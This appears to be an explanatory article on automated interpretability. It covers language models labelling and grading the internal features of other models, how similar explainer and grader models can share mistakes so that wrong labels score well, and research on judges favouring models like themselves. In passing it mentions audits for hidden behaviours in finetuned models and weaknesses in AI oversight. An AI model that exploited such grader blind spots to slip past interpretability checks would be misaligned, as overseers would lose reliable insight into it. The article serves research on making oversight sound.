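# Correlated errors when AI systems explain and grade the internals of similar AI systems

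## How language models label and grade the parts of other models

Automated interpretability is a family of methods in which language models describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of other language models respond to. The model under study is the target model. Another model, the explainer, receives text that activates one part of the target and writes a label, which is a short description of what that text has in common. A grader, which many papers call a "scorer", then tests the label. Researchers work this way because a modern model has far too many parts for people to describe by hand, but it means that language models are checking language models. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement self-referential and point out that nobody has a list of correct labels to check the results against.

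The models in these roles also tend to be similar. They have usually been trained on similar text, two of them may come from the same company, and often a single model both explains and grades. If similar models make similar mistakes, the grader can accept a wrong label for the same reason the explainer produced it, and the score will not reflect the error.

### Neurons, activations and features

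A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The network's layers update these numbers in turn, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the model produces on a given piece of text. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer and produces one number per token.

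Many neurons seem to represent several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe with a short label. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* retells the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

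Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came in as a way of untangling the mixture. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the target. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, and each of those directions is a feature. In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, x is the layer's activation on one token, and the SAE computes

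h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are lists of numbers, all of which the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h gives the strength of one feature on that token, and the matching column of D is the feature's direction. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction of x. The term with λ penalises activity in h, so most features stay at zero on any given token. The active features are often easier to name than neurons. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which a reader would label as mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which is about typing errors.

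Labeling features by hand is hard because there are so many of them. The SAE in Kim and colleagues' case study represents the 3,584 numbers at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, with 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues report that SAEs usually have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that people usually inspect around a hundred by hand. Each SAE covers only one layer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used SAEs of about 131,000 features on each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, or roughly 5.5 million features for one fairly small model. At five minutes a label, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 230 years to label them all.

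### Explain, simulate, score

Most later work adapts a method from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, an already old model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to grade those labels. This was before SAEs were widely used, and they labelled neurons directly.

1. They passed tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the number as 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each; Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university reading notes, give 50,000.
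2. For each neuron they picked out the excerpts with the highest activations (five in Lee and colleagues' account, 20 in Atkinson and Feucht's) and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it. GPT-4 answered with a short label.
3. They then gave GPT-4 the label without the activations, together with excerpts that had played no part in writing it, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. This is the simulation.
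4. The label's score was the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones.

The correlation is Pearson's. Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

The result is 1 when the simulation rises and falls exactly in step with the neuron, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. A made-up neuron on a five-token text illustrates this.

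| | They | will | return | home | soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated from the label "words about going back" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from the label "verbs and places" | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For "words about going back", the top of the fraction is 60 and the two sums underneath are 48 and 80, so r = 60/√3840, or about 0.97. The simulation missed the weak activation on "home", but this barely lowered the score. For "verbs and places", the top is 20 and the sums are 48 and 30, so r is about 0.53, even though the label is far too broad. Doubling every simulated number would not change either score.

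The score compares the target model's real activations with those GPT-4 simulates from the label. Because the real activations come from the target, a label cannot earn a high score just by reading well. The simulated activations depend entirely on how GPT-4 understands the label, so the score depends on both the label and its reader. A different reader might simulate different activations from the same words.

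A neuron that rarely activates is hard to score on random text because most excerpts don't activate it. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random and top-activating excerpts. They also used a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations in GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output shifts. This shift is compared with the one caused by replacing the neuron's activation with its average. According to Atkinson and Feucht, ablation scoring was the gold standard, but it took a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which tracked it reasonably well.

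GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. It says that labels scoring this high account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour "according to GPT‑4", a qualifier that later users of such scores have not always kept. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply as the target model grew. Larger explainer models improved scores slowly, but GPT-4's labels still fell short of those from human contractors.

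Some neurons probably scored low because they were hard to explain. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions (combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well, alternating between labeling a direction and adjusting it to raise its score. The directions they found averaged 0.718 on the mixed excerpts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. SAEs later produced many directions without using an explainer in the search.

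OpenAI's page also describes limits that apply even to labels with good scores. The labels describe which text activates a neuron but not how the neuron then affects the model's output. A neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might help keep a count of sentences. A label also describes only a correlation on the sampled text, so one with a high score could perform very badly on other kinds of text.

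### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a number for every token, which becomes very expensive for millions of features. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline using Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The group's later paper, by Paulo and colleagues, developed the pipeline and the current versions of the two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing.

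The saving comes from asking the grader an easier question. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting its activation mostly means predicting whether it is on or off. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the grader receives the label and a shuffled batch of five short texts, and answers 1 for each text in which the feature should be active somewhere and 0 for each of the others. It does not have to identify which word activated the feature. Given a label about the tight end position in American football, the grader should answer 1 for a snippet about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for a snippet about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

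Fuzzing does test that. Each text has some of its tokens between delimiters, and the grader judges whether every marked token fits the label. For example, marking "tight end" is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches is wrong. EleutherAI's original method creates the wrong items by marking random inactive tokens in texts where the feature is active. The version behind Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score marks random tokens in texts where the feature is silent. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that, because of how the items are built, a simple rule can judge many of them correctly without the label.

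Both tests usually draw their active texts from the whole range of activation strengths. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 inactive ones. The fuzzing score on Neuronpedia is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active items the grader accepts and the share of inactive items it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. In Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while a label picked at random scored 0.51 on both.

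The prices below are their estimates, with 100 test texts per feature.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

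The price gap is wider in practice than in the middle rows. All-at-once simulation needs the probabilities the grader assigns to the tokens in its own prompt, and the companies that sell access to the strongest closed models do not provide them. A researcher without a local model has to simulate token by token, which costs roughly thirty times as much as detection or fuzzing.

EleutherAI also argued that simulation scores broad labels too highly, much as in the five-token example. For example, a feature might be active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A grader given the label "the word stop" will predict activity on every "stop", but its predictions can still correlate strongly with the feature's real activity. Detection and fuzzing deliberately include texts where the feature is inactive, so false positives lower the label's score. EleutherAI acknowledged that this only partly solves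 the problem, because a random inactive text will rarely contain the word "stop".

The tests can also disagree sharply about one label, so an "interpretability score" means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with a label about verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since the grader could see that a marked "is" fitted, but 0.43 on detection, since plenty of text contains "is" and the label does not separate the active cases from the rest. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing because a marked address is easy to recognise, but 0.19 on simulation because it is hard to predict which pieces of the address the feature picks out. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

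### Where the labels and scores end up

Most people who encounter these labels do so on Neuronpedia, an open platform for searching more than 50 million features and other directions inside models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others. Neuronpedia still offers the 2023 prompt as an explanation type, *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer models in GPT-4's place. One feature of Gemma 2 2B has four labels from that prompt, written by GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and all four describe words of quantity or degree. This agreement could be four independent confirmations or the result of a habit the models share. Many features have only one label, which is untested. For example, the only label for one feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B is "at least 6 months", written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the feature's page lists "No Scores".

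Researchers also use scores to compare SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and one of its eight measures is an automated interpretability score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure, which uses 29 windows of 21 tokens for each feature. The judge model receives 15 windows with the active tokens in brackets and writes a label. It then receives the other 14 without brackets and predicts which ones contain activity. The score is its accuracy. *DLM-Scope* (2026) follows a similar protocol for Dream-7B, a diffusion model, which is a newer type of language model, and uses GPT-4o mini as the judge in both stages. It is doubtful that such scores can support comparisons between designs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that choices such as the text corpus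 and the random draw of examples affected the scores more than the SAE's design did.

Scores sometimes determine which features a finished tool can use. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detector for machine-written text that computes a simulation score for every feature and discards those below a threshold. The detector explains each verdict by listing the labels of the features that contributed most to it. A person whose essay it flags would be given GPT-style labels as the reasons.

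Mistakes matter even more in safety work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated it with tools that included SAE features and natural language autoencoders, a newer method that turns an activation directly into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work with near-term benefits, including finding out why models misbehave.

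Some of this work has recently returned from features to neurons. Cammarata, who first had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now argues that most neurons are legible and that the field misread the classic evidence to the contrary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, have AI agents write the neuron descriptions and test them with checks that include detection and simulation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choose neurons partly by their automated descriptions, sometimes using a Claude agent to choose, and use those neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. If Cammarata is right, SAEs may matter less in future, but language models would still write the labels.

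### Where likeness can enter

The table lists who did what in some of the pipelines above.

| Work | Target | Explainer | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| *DLM-Scope* | Dream-7B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Apertus-8B | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash |
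| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.1 70B |

The similarity between explainer and grader is the easiest to see, and in every row one model fills both roles for at least some of the labels. A model that grades its own label interprets it through the same associations that produced it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce self-preference, the tendency of a grader to score its own output too high. They expect the effect to be milder here because the grader only sorts texts into active and inactive and does not rate quality. This is reasonable, but their system does not test it.

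The explainer and target can also be similar, as when Gemini labels Gemma or Llama 3.1 70B labels a smaller Llama model. The similarity is sometimes deliberate. Paulo and colleagues mention cheaper methods in which the target explains its own features, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, initialise both halves of their system as copies of the target. A similar model may well recognise concepts that a less similar one would miss, but it may also share the target's blind spots.

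The similarity between grader and target gets the least attention. A grader that responds to text much as the target does could, in principle, predict the target's activations partly from its own responses, which would give a vague label a higher score than an unrelated grader would. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both to write and to grade labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B, so the labeler and grader were the same model, and both were closely related to the target.

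## Which shared mistakes can survive grading

When one model both writes and grades a label, the obvious safeguard is a second grader. How much it helps depends on how often the two graders misgrade the same labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) worked this out for two models judging the same factual claims in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They use the term "false agreement" for cases where both models accept a false claim. The same algebra applies to labels.

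### Two graders and one wrong label

Take only the wrong labels. Let E₁ be 1 when the first grader passes a wrong label and 0 when it rejects it, and let p₁ be the share of wrong labels it passes. Define E₂ and p₂ in the same way for the second grader. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both graders pass the label, so the average of this product is the false-agreement rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here gives

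Cov(E₁, E₂) = P(both pass) − p₁p₂

The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so

P(both pass) = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from a tendency to fail on the same labels.

Suppose an explainer has written 3,000 wrong labels and each of two graders passes 600 of them, or 20%. Then p₁p₂ is 0.04 and √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) is 0.16.

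| Error correlation r | Share both pass | Wrong labels both pass | Share of the first grader's 600 mistakes that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04 | 120 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | 360 | 40% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 600 | 0% |

A more independent grader is not automatically better. By the formula, the two graders above jointly pass 240 wrong labels when r = 0.25. The total would still be 240 if the second grader were replaced with a completely independent but weaker one that passes 40% of wrong labels.

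When the graders differ in accuracy, r is harder to interpret. The overlap in their errors can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, so even complete overlap can give a correlation that looks moderate. Gorbett and colleagues use error rates of 10% and 5% as an example. Independent errors would overlap on 0.5% of items, and the maximum overlap is 5%. At that maximum, the less accurate model makes every mistake the better one makes and so would catch none of them, yet r is only about 0.69.

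Adding graders helps less when their biases are correlated. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers a panel of k evaluators that average their scores and whose biases have pairwise correlation r. Such a panel removes bias about as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent evaluators, which is only 1.1 for twelve evaluators with r = 0.9. Averaging also reduces the twelve evaluators' random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel's scores look much steadier but remain almost as biased.

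We also can't measure the size of the overlap from the graders' votes, because when both graders pass a label, the record looks the same whether the label is right or wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by pairing each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If a model accepts both, we know it has made a mistake without doing the arithmetic. In their illustration, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so we can detect the mistake from the contradiction. In the other 4, both models hold the wrong view consistently, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that we cannot distinguish this from agreement on the truth using the votes alone.

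### The case for grading against real activations

Simulation, detection and fuzzing check the grader's answers against the target's real activations, so they don't rely on votes alone. This is the best reason to think that similarity between the explainer and the grader does limited harm.

A feature might be active on dates in all kinds of text, but most strongly on dates in contracts. An explainer given the top examples, which all come from contracts, would label the feature "legal contracts". A grader that is given the same examples and rates only how plausible the label looks would approve it. If both models tend to identify topics before formats, they share the mistake and the rating doesn't reveal it.

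A detection grader might then receive the label "legal contracts" and 50 active texts from the whole range of activation strengths, of which 15 are contracts and the rest are diaries, news reports and match results. Going by the label, the grader accepts only the 15 contracts. Even if it rejects every inactive text, its balanced accuracy is only 65%. The grader may find the label natural, but that doesn't raise the score, because the target had computed its activations before the explainer or grader wrote anything. A false belief shared by the explainer and grader will usually lower the score, since it leads to wrong predictions.

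Researchers often try to correct a panel of judges against an outside reference set. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) deals with the general condition for this to work, which is that the reference must be free of the judges' shared errors. Unlike a set of essay grades, activations don't reflect any grader's taste, so as a record of what the target did on a given text, they are about as clean a reference as a language-model grader ever gets.

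However, the answer key covers only the texts in the test, and the grader still has to turn the label's words into predictions. Both allow errors, and the choice of texts probably allows more.

### A wrong label that scores 98%

Suppose a feature is active on "not" only after a modal verb, as in "should not" or "might not", and the explainer labels it "negation". The detection test has 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. Two of the random texts contain another negation, such as "did not" or "never". The grader accepts all 50 activating texts and rejects 48 of the 50 random ones, so the label's balanced accuracy is (100% + 96%) / 2, or 98%.

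The label does far worse on the corpus as a whole. If the feature is active on 1% of texts, then 10,000 texts include 100 active ones. At the rate in the random sample, about 396 of the other 9,900 contain some other negation. A reader who trusts the label expects the feature to be active in 496 texts and is right about 100 of them, or one in five. Longer texts would contain more negations and lower the test score a little, but the label would still score 90% if 10 of the 50 random texts contained another negation.

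Using a different grader would not reveal the problem. The two wrong answers come from reading "negation" correctly, so any competent grader, including a person, would give the same 100 answers. On labels like this, even unrelated graders make the same mistake because they all see the same uninformative test texts.

The example is invented, but OpenAI's 2023 project found the same pattern in the "stop" neuron from the previous section, which is active only after words like "don't". According to the project's credits, Leo Gao discovered the neuron and first noticed that the labels were too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this failure gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

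Balanced accuracy penalizes an overly broad label less when the feature is rarer. If a feature is active on 1% of texts and a label covers all of those plus an equal number of others, half of the label's predictions of activity are wrong. But the wrongly included texts are only one in 99 of the inactive texts, so balanced accuracy falls from 100% to about 99.5%.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for scoring explanations of neurons in vision and language models. They added random texts or images to a correct concept until it covered twice as many items, which should lower its score noticeably. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of neurons. The measure Bills and colleagues used, correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random items, fell noticeably for 60%. The tests used ground-truth concept labels instead of a language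 model's answers, so a poor grader cannot have caused these failures.

The ordinary correlation, on items drawn evenly from the whole dataset, passed the same check for 99.9% of neurons. It is hard to use on SAE features because they are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant text, so a random sample would need about a million texts to include 100 active ones. Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to use GPT-4 to measure how often a label's predictions of activity are right. They tried labels made of word patterns with wildcards, which a program can match against text without a grader, but such patterns can express much less than English.

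Simulation scoring has the same gap, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed with a neuron active only on "2000" and a label that reads "year 2000 and 2001". The 2023 score used ten texts, five with top activations and five random. If a share q of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

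1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is one in a thousand, the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time, and a label that is wrong about half of what it names can get a perfect score. The "other negations" in the example are much more common, appearing in 4% of texts, but none of the five random texts would contain them about 82% of the time.

Scores also depend on which examples are randomly drawn, even when the grader stays the same. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, van der Ben and colleagues traced 59% of the variance in simulation scores to the draw alone, and the ten best features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Averaging over repeated draws would reduce this error, but it would not help with "negation", because each new random sample contains about as few counterexamples as the last.

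### Near misses

A test with near-miss negatives, which are texts that resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive, would help. It could replace the 50 random texts with 50 that contain "did not", "never" or "no" but don't have "not" after a modal verb. The grader, still using the label "negation", would accept all 100 texts, and balanced accuracy would drop from 98% to 50%, the same as guessing. The corrected label, "'not' after a modal verb", would score close to 100% on either test.

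Near misses are hard to find without already knowing the right label. One option is to have a language model suggest them. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the labels using the real activations on them. This works only if the suggestions include the relevant contrast, and a model similar to the explainer may well leave out the same contrast the explainer missed. EleutherAI also remarked that models are not very good at writing text that almost contains a concept.

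The SAE can supply near misses too. A large SAE often has several features for variants of one concept, so a text that activates one of them may be a near miss for another. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 by choosing features whose directions were close together, but left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly handle similar features that are active on the same text.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a more systematic version, called discrimination scoring, to address labels that fit many features at once. In one published set, "plural nouns" is the label for a group of 101 features, so it cannot fully describe any of them. Discrimination scoring compares each feature with the features whose activity overlaps most with its own, using sampled pairs of texts that should tell the two features apart. The grader rates how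 well the label fits each text, and the score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating.

An advantage of near misses from the SAE is that no language model has to generate them, but they depend on what the SAE has learned. If no feature is active on "did not", the test may never include the phrase, and the explanation "negation" will pass again.

### Words that only the models read alike

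Using a different model as the grader helps when the mistake lies in how the grader interprets the label. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) explain why in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which studies image models. If the explainer misuses a concept in its label, or writes the label in a code that people can't read, a grader that shares the error or the code will still predict the neuron's activations correctly. They conclude that the explainer and grader should be different models and that the grader's predictions should resemble a person's.

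Suppose a feature is active on every verb form ending in "-ing", and the explainer labels it "gerunds". A gerund is a verb form used as a noun, as in "running is tiring", so the verb in "she was running" isn't one. If the explainer and grader both use the word loosely, the grader predicts activity on both uses and the label scores almost perfectly. A linguist would wrongly conclude from the label that the feature is inactive on "she was running". Comparing the grader's predictions with the real activations doesn't reveal the mistake, because the predictions are correct.

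Swapping in a stricter grader can expose the error, because it would reject the "she was running" texts and the score would fall. This works only if the new grader hasn't learned the same loose usage from the same web pages. Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is only partial, because their explainer and grader are different models from the same family, SigLIP, which matches images with text. They did, however, also calibrate both models on human-labelled images. Atkinson and Feucht report that in 2023 OpenAI checked for unreadable but predictive labels by confirming that people preferred the labels with higher scores. This makes a widespread private code unlikely in that project, but people could easily prefer the label "gerunds" too. Training the explainer and grader together is riskier, because it could turn loose usage into a private code.

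*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses both wording and test texts. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, open models from different companies, each write labels and test the other's. The test uses up to 50 texts on which the feature is active and 50 random inactive ones, plus a separate set of up to 50 inactive texts on which a similar feature is active. The paper reports results for the random and the harder inactive texts separately, so readers can see when a good score depends on easy texts.

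### Good labels that graders cannot use

Graders can also share mistakes that make scores too low. A label helps a grader only if the grader can recognise the concept in a text. Paulo and colleagues got lower detection and fuzzing scores from smaller graders, and higher simulation scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 70B. EleutherAI had earlier found that the grader's size affected the score even when the label stayed the same.

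Models from different companies can share a weakness of this kind. Language models process text as tokens and have no direct access to the letters inside them. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce and sort test phrases, most of its mistakes concerned labels about form, such as spelling. Several graders could fail a correct label like "words with a double letter" for this reason. Newer models probably handle spelling better, but a simple program avoids the problem altogether, and Huang and colleagues used one for such labels.

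The false-agreement formula also applies here, with p₁ and p₂ now the shares of good labels that each grader rejects. If researchers discard low-scoring features, the remaining ones will over-represent concepts that are easy for language models. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight randomly chosen features that scored 0.6 or less but responded reliably to new text similar to their examples, and reports that such features tend to be interpretable anyway. It is unclear whether the explainer or the grader caused those low scores.

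### Labels that predict activity but misstate the effect

Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. Activations on sampled text show only what the model encodes, so the explainer and grader may make the same mistake about a feature's role without affecting the score.

Some features are also much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI gives the example of a Pythia feature that is active on various function words and punctuation marks, which is how Llama first labeled it. The feature makes tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely, and EleutherAI's preferred label is that it promotes gendered pronouns. To use this label in a detection test, a grader would have to guess from the preceding text whether Pythia was about to produce such a pronoun, so the more informative label could easily get the lower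 score.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that labels based on a feature's top-activating texts were better at predicting when the feature is active, but labels based on its influence on the output did better in tests of causal effect. Switching graders or adding near-miss negatives does not show whether a label describes the causal effect correctly, because the grading still covers only when the feature is active.

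### The size of the correlation

Researchers cannot determine r for a real labeling pipeline from theory alone. In the example with 3,000 wrong labels, the number of joint passes could be anywhere from 120 to 600 if the graders' errors are independent or positively correlated. To narrow that range, researchers would need a set of labels they know to be wrong, which real features do not come with.

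In other grading tasks, the average error correlation was 0.21 among the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) and 0.39 among the nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Those values would mean about 221 and 308 joint passes. These figures are rough because those judges were not reading labels of model internals, and their correlations cover all the items they judged, whereas the r in the formula concerns only the wrong labels. Estimating the shared error indirectly has not worked so far. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* offers an estimator for the error that a reference set shares with its judges, but every real panel tested failed the check that the estimator's assumptions require.

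A direct measurement would also have to separate the effect of shared test texts from the effect of similar models. If two graders receive the same 100 texts and both pass the explanation "negation", their agreement raises r just as a shared misconception would. Only a study that varies both the texts and the graders could show how much of the correlation comes from the models' similarity.

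## How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have no set of feature labels known to be wrong, so they have mostly measured shared error on exam questions, factual claims and judgments about short texts. These tasks don't involve labeling neurons or features, but the results give some idea of how much different models' mistakes overlap, and how much less they overlap when the models come from different companies.

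### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses answers from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 42% of the questions both got wrong on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. If they had picked randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace and 33% on Helm.

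Some of this excess must come from the questions, because exam writers include tempting wrong options, and two students who have never met will often choose the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

In a regression on the HuggingFace data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. By these figures, when both models are wrong, two strong models from different companies agree more often than two average models from the same company. The strong models are wrong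 less often, though, so they don't necessarily share more mistakes in total.

A company's name is also a poor guide to where a model came from. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions on Helm, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A researcher who used one as explainer and the other as grader would, for practical purposes, be using the same model for both, even though they come from different companies.

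### Judges and the models they resemble

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a quantity they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To get the observed agreement c_obs, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option of a question, add up the products, and average over all questions. The result is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement c_exp is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has m options, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, then

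c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

If two models each assign the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.413. If their observed agreement is 0.56, CAPA is (0.56 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413), or about 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to the models most similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity, as measured by CAPA. Much of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example,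 marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

Kim, Garg and colleagues give a simple mechanism for this kind of bias. They used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking the others. A wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. Scoring labels against real activations prevents bias from this source, but rating how good a label looks does not.

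Both studies found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This correlation comes from models that are now old and only from multiple-choice questions, and its cause is unclear.

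### Hard questions or shared habits

One possible cause is that some questions are hard for everyone. Two models that both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will have correlated errors even if they have nothing else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined the two leaderboards with this in mind, and one of them, Nikhil Garg, had worked on the earlier study with Kim. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

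σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

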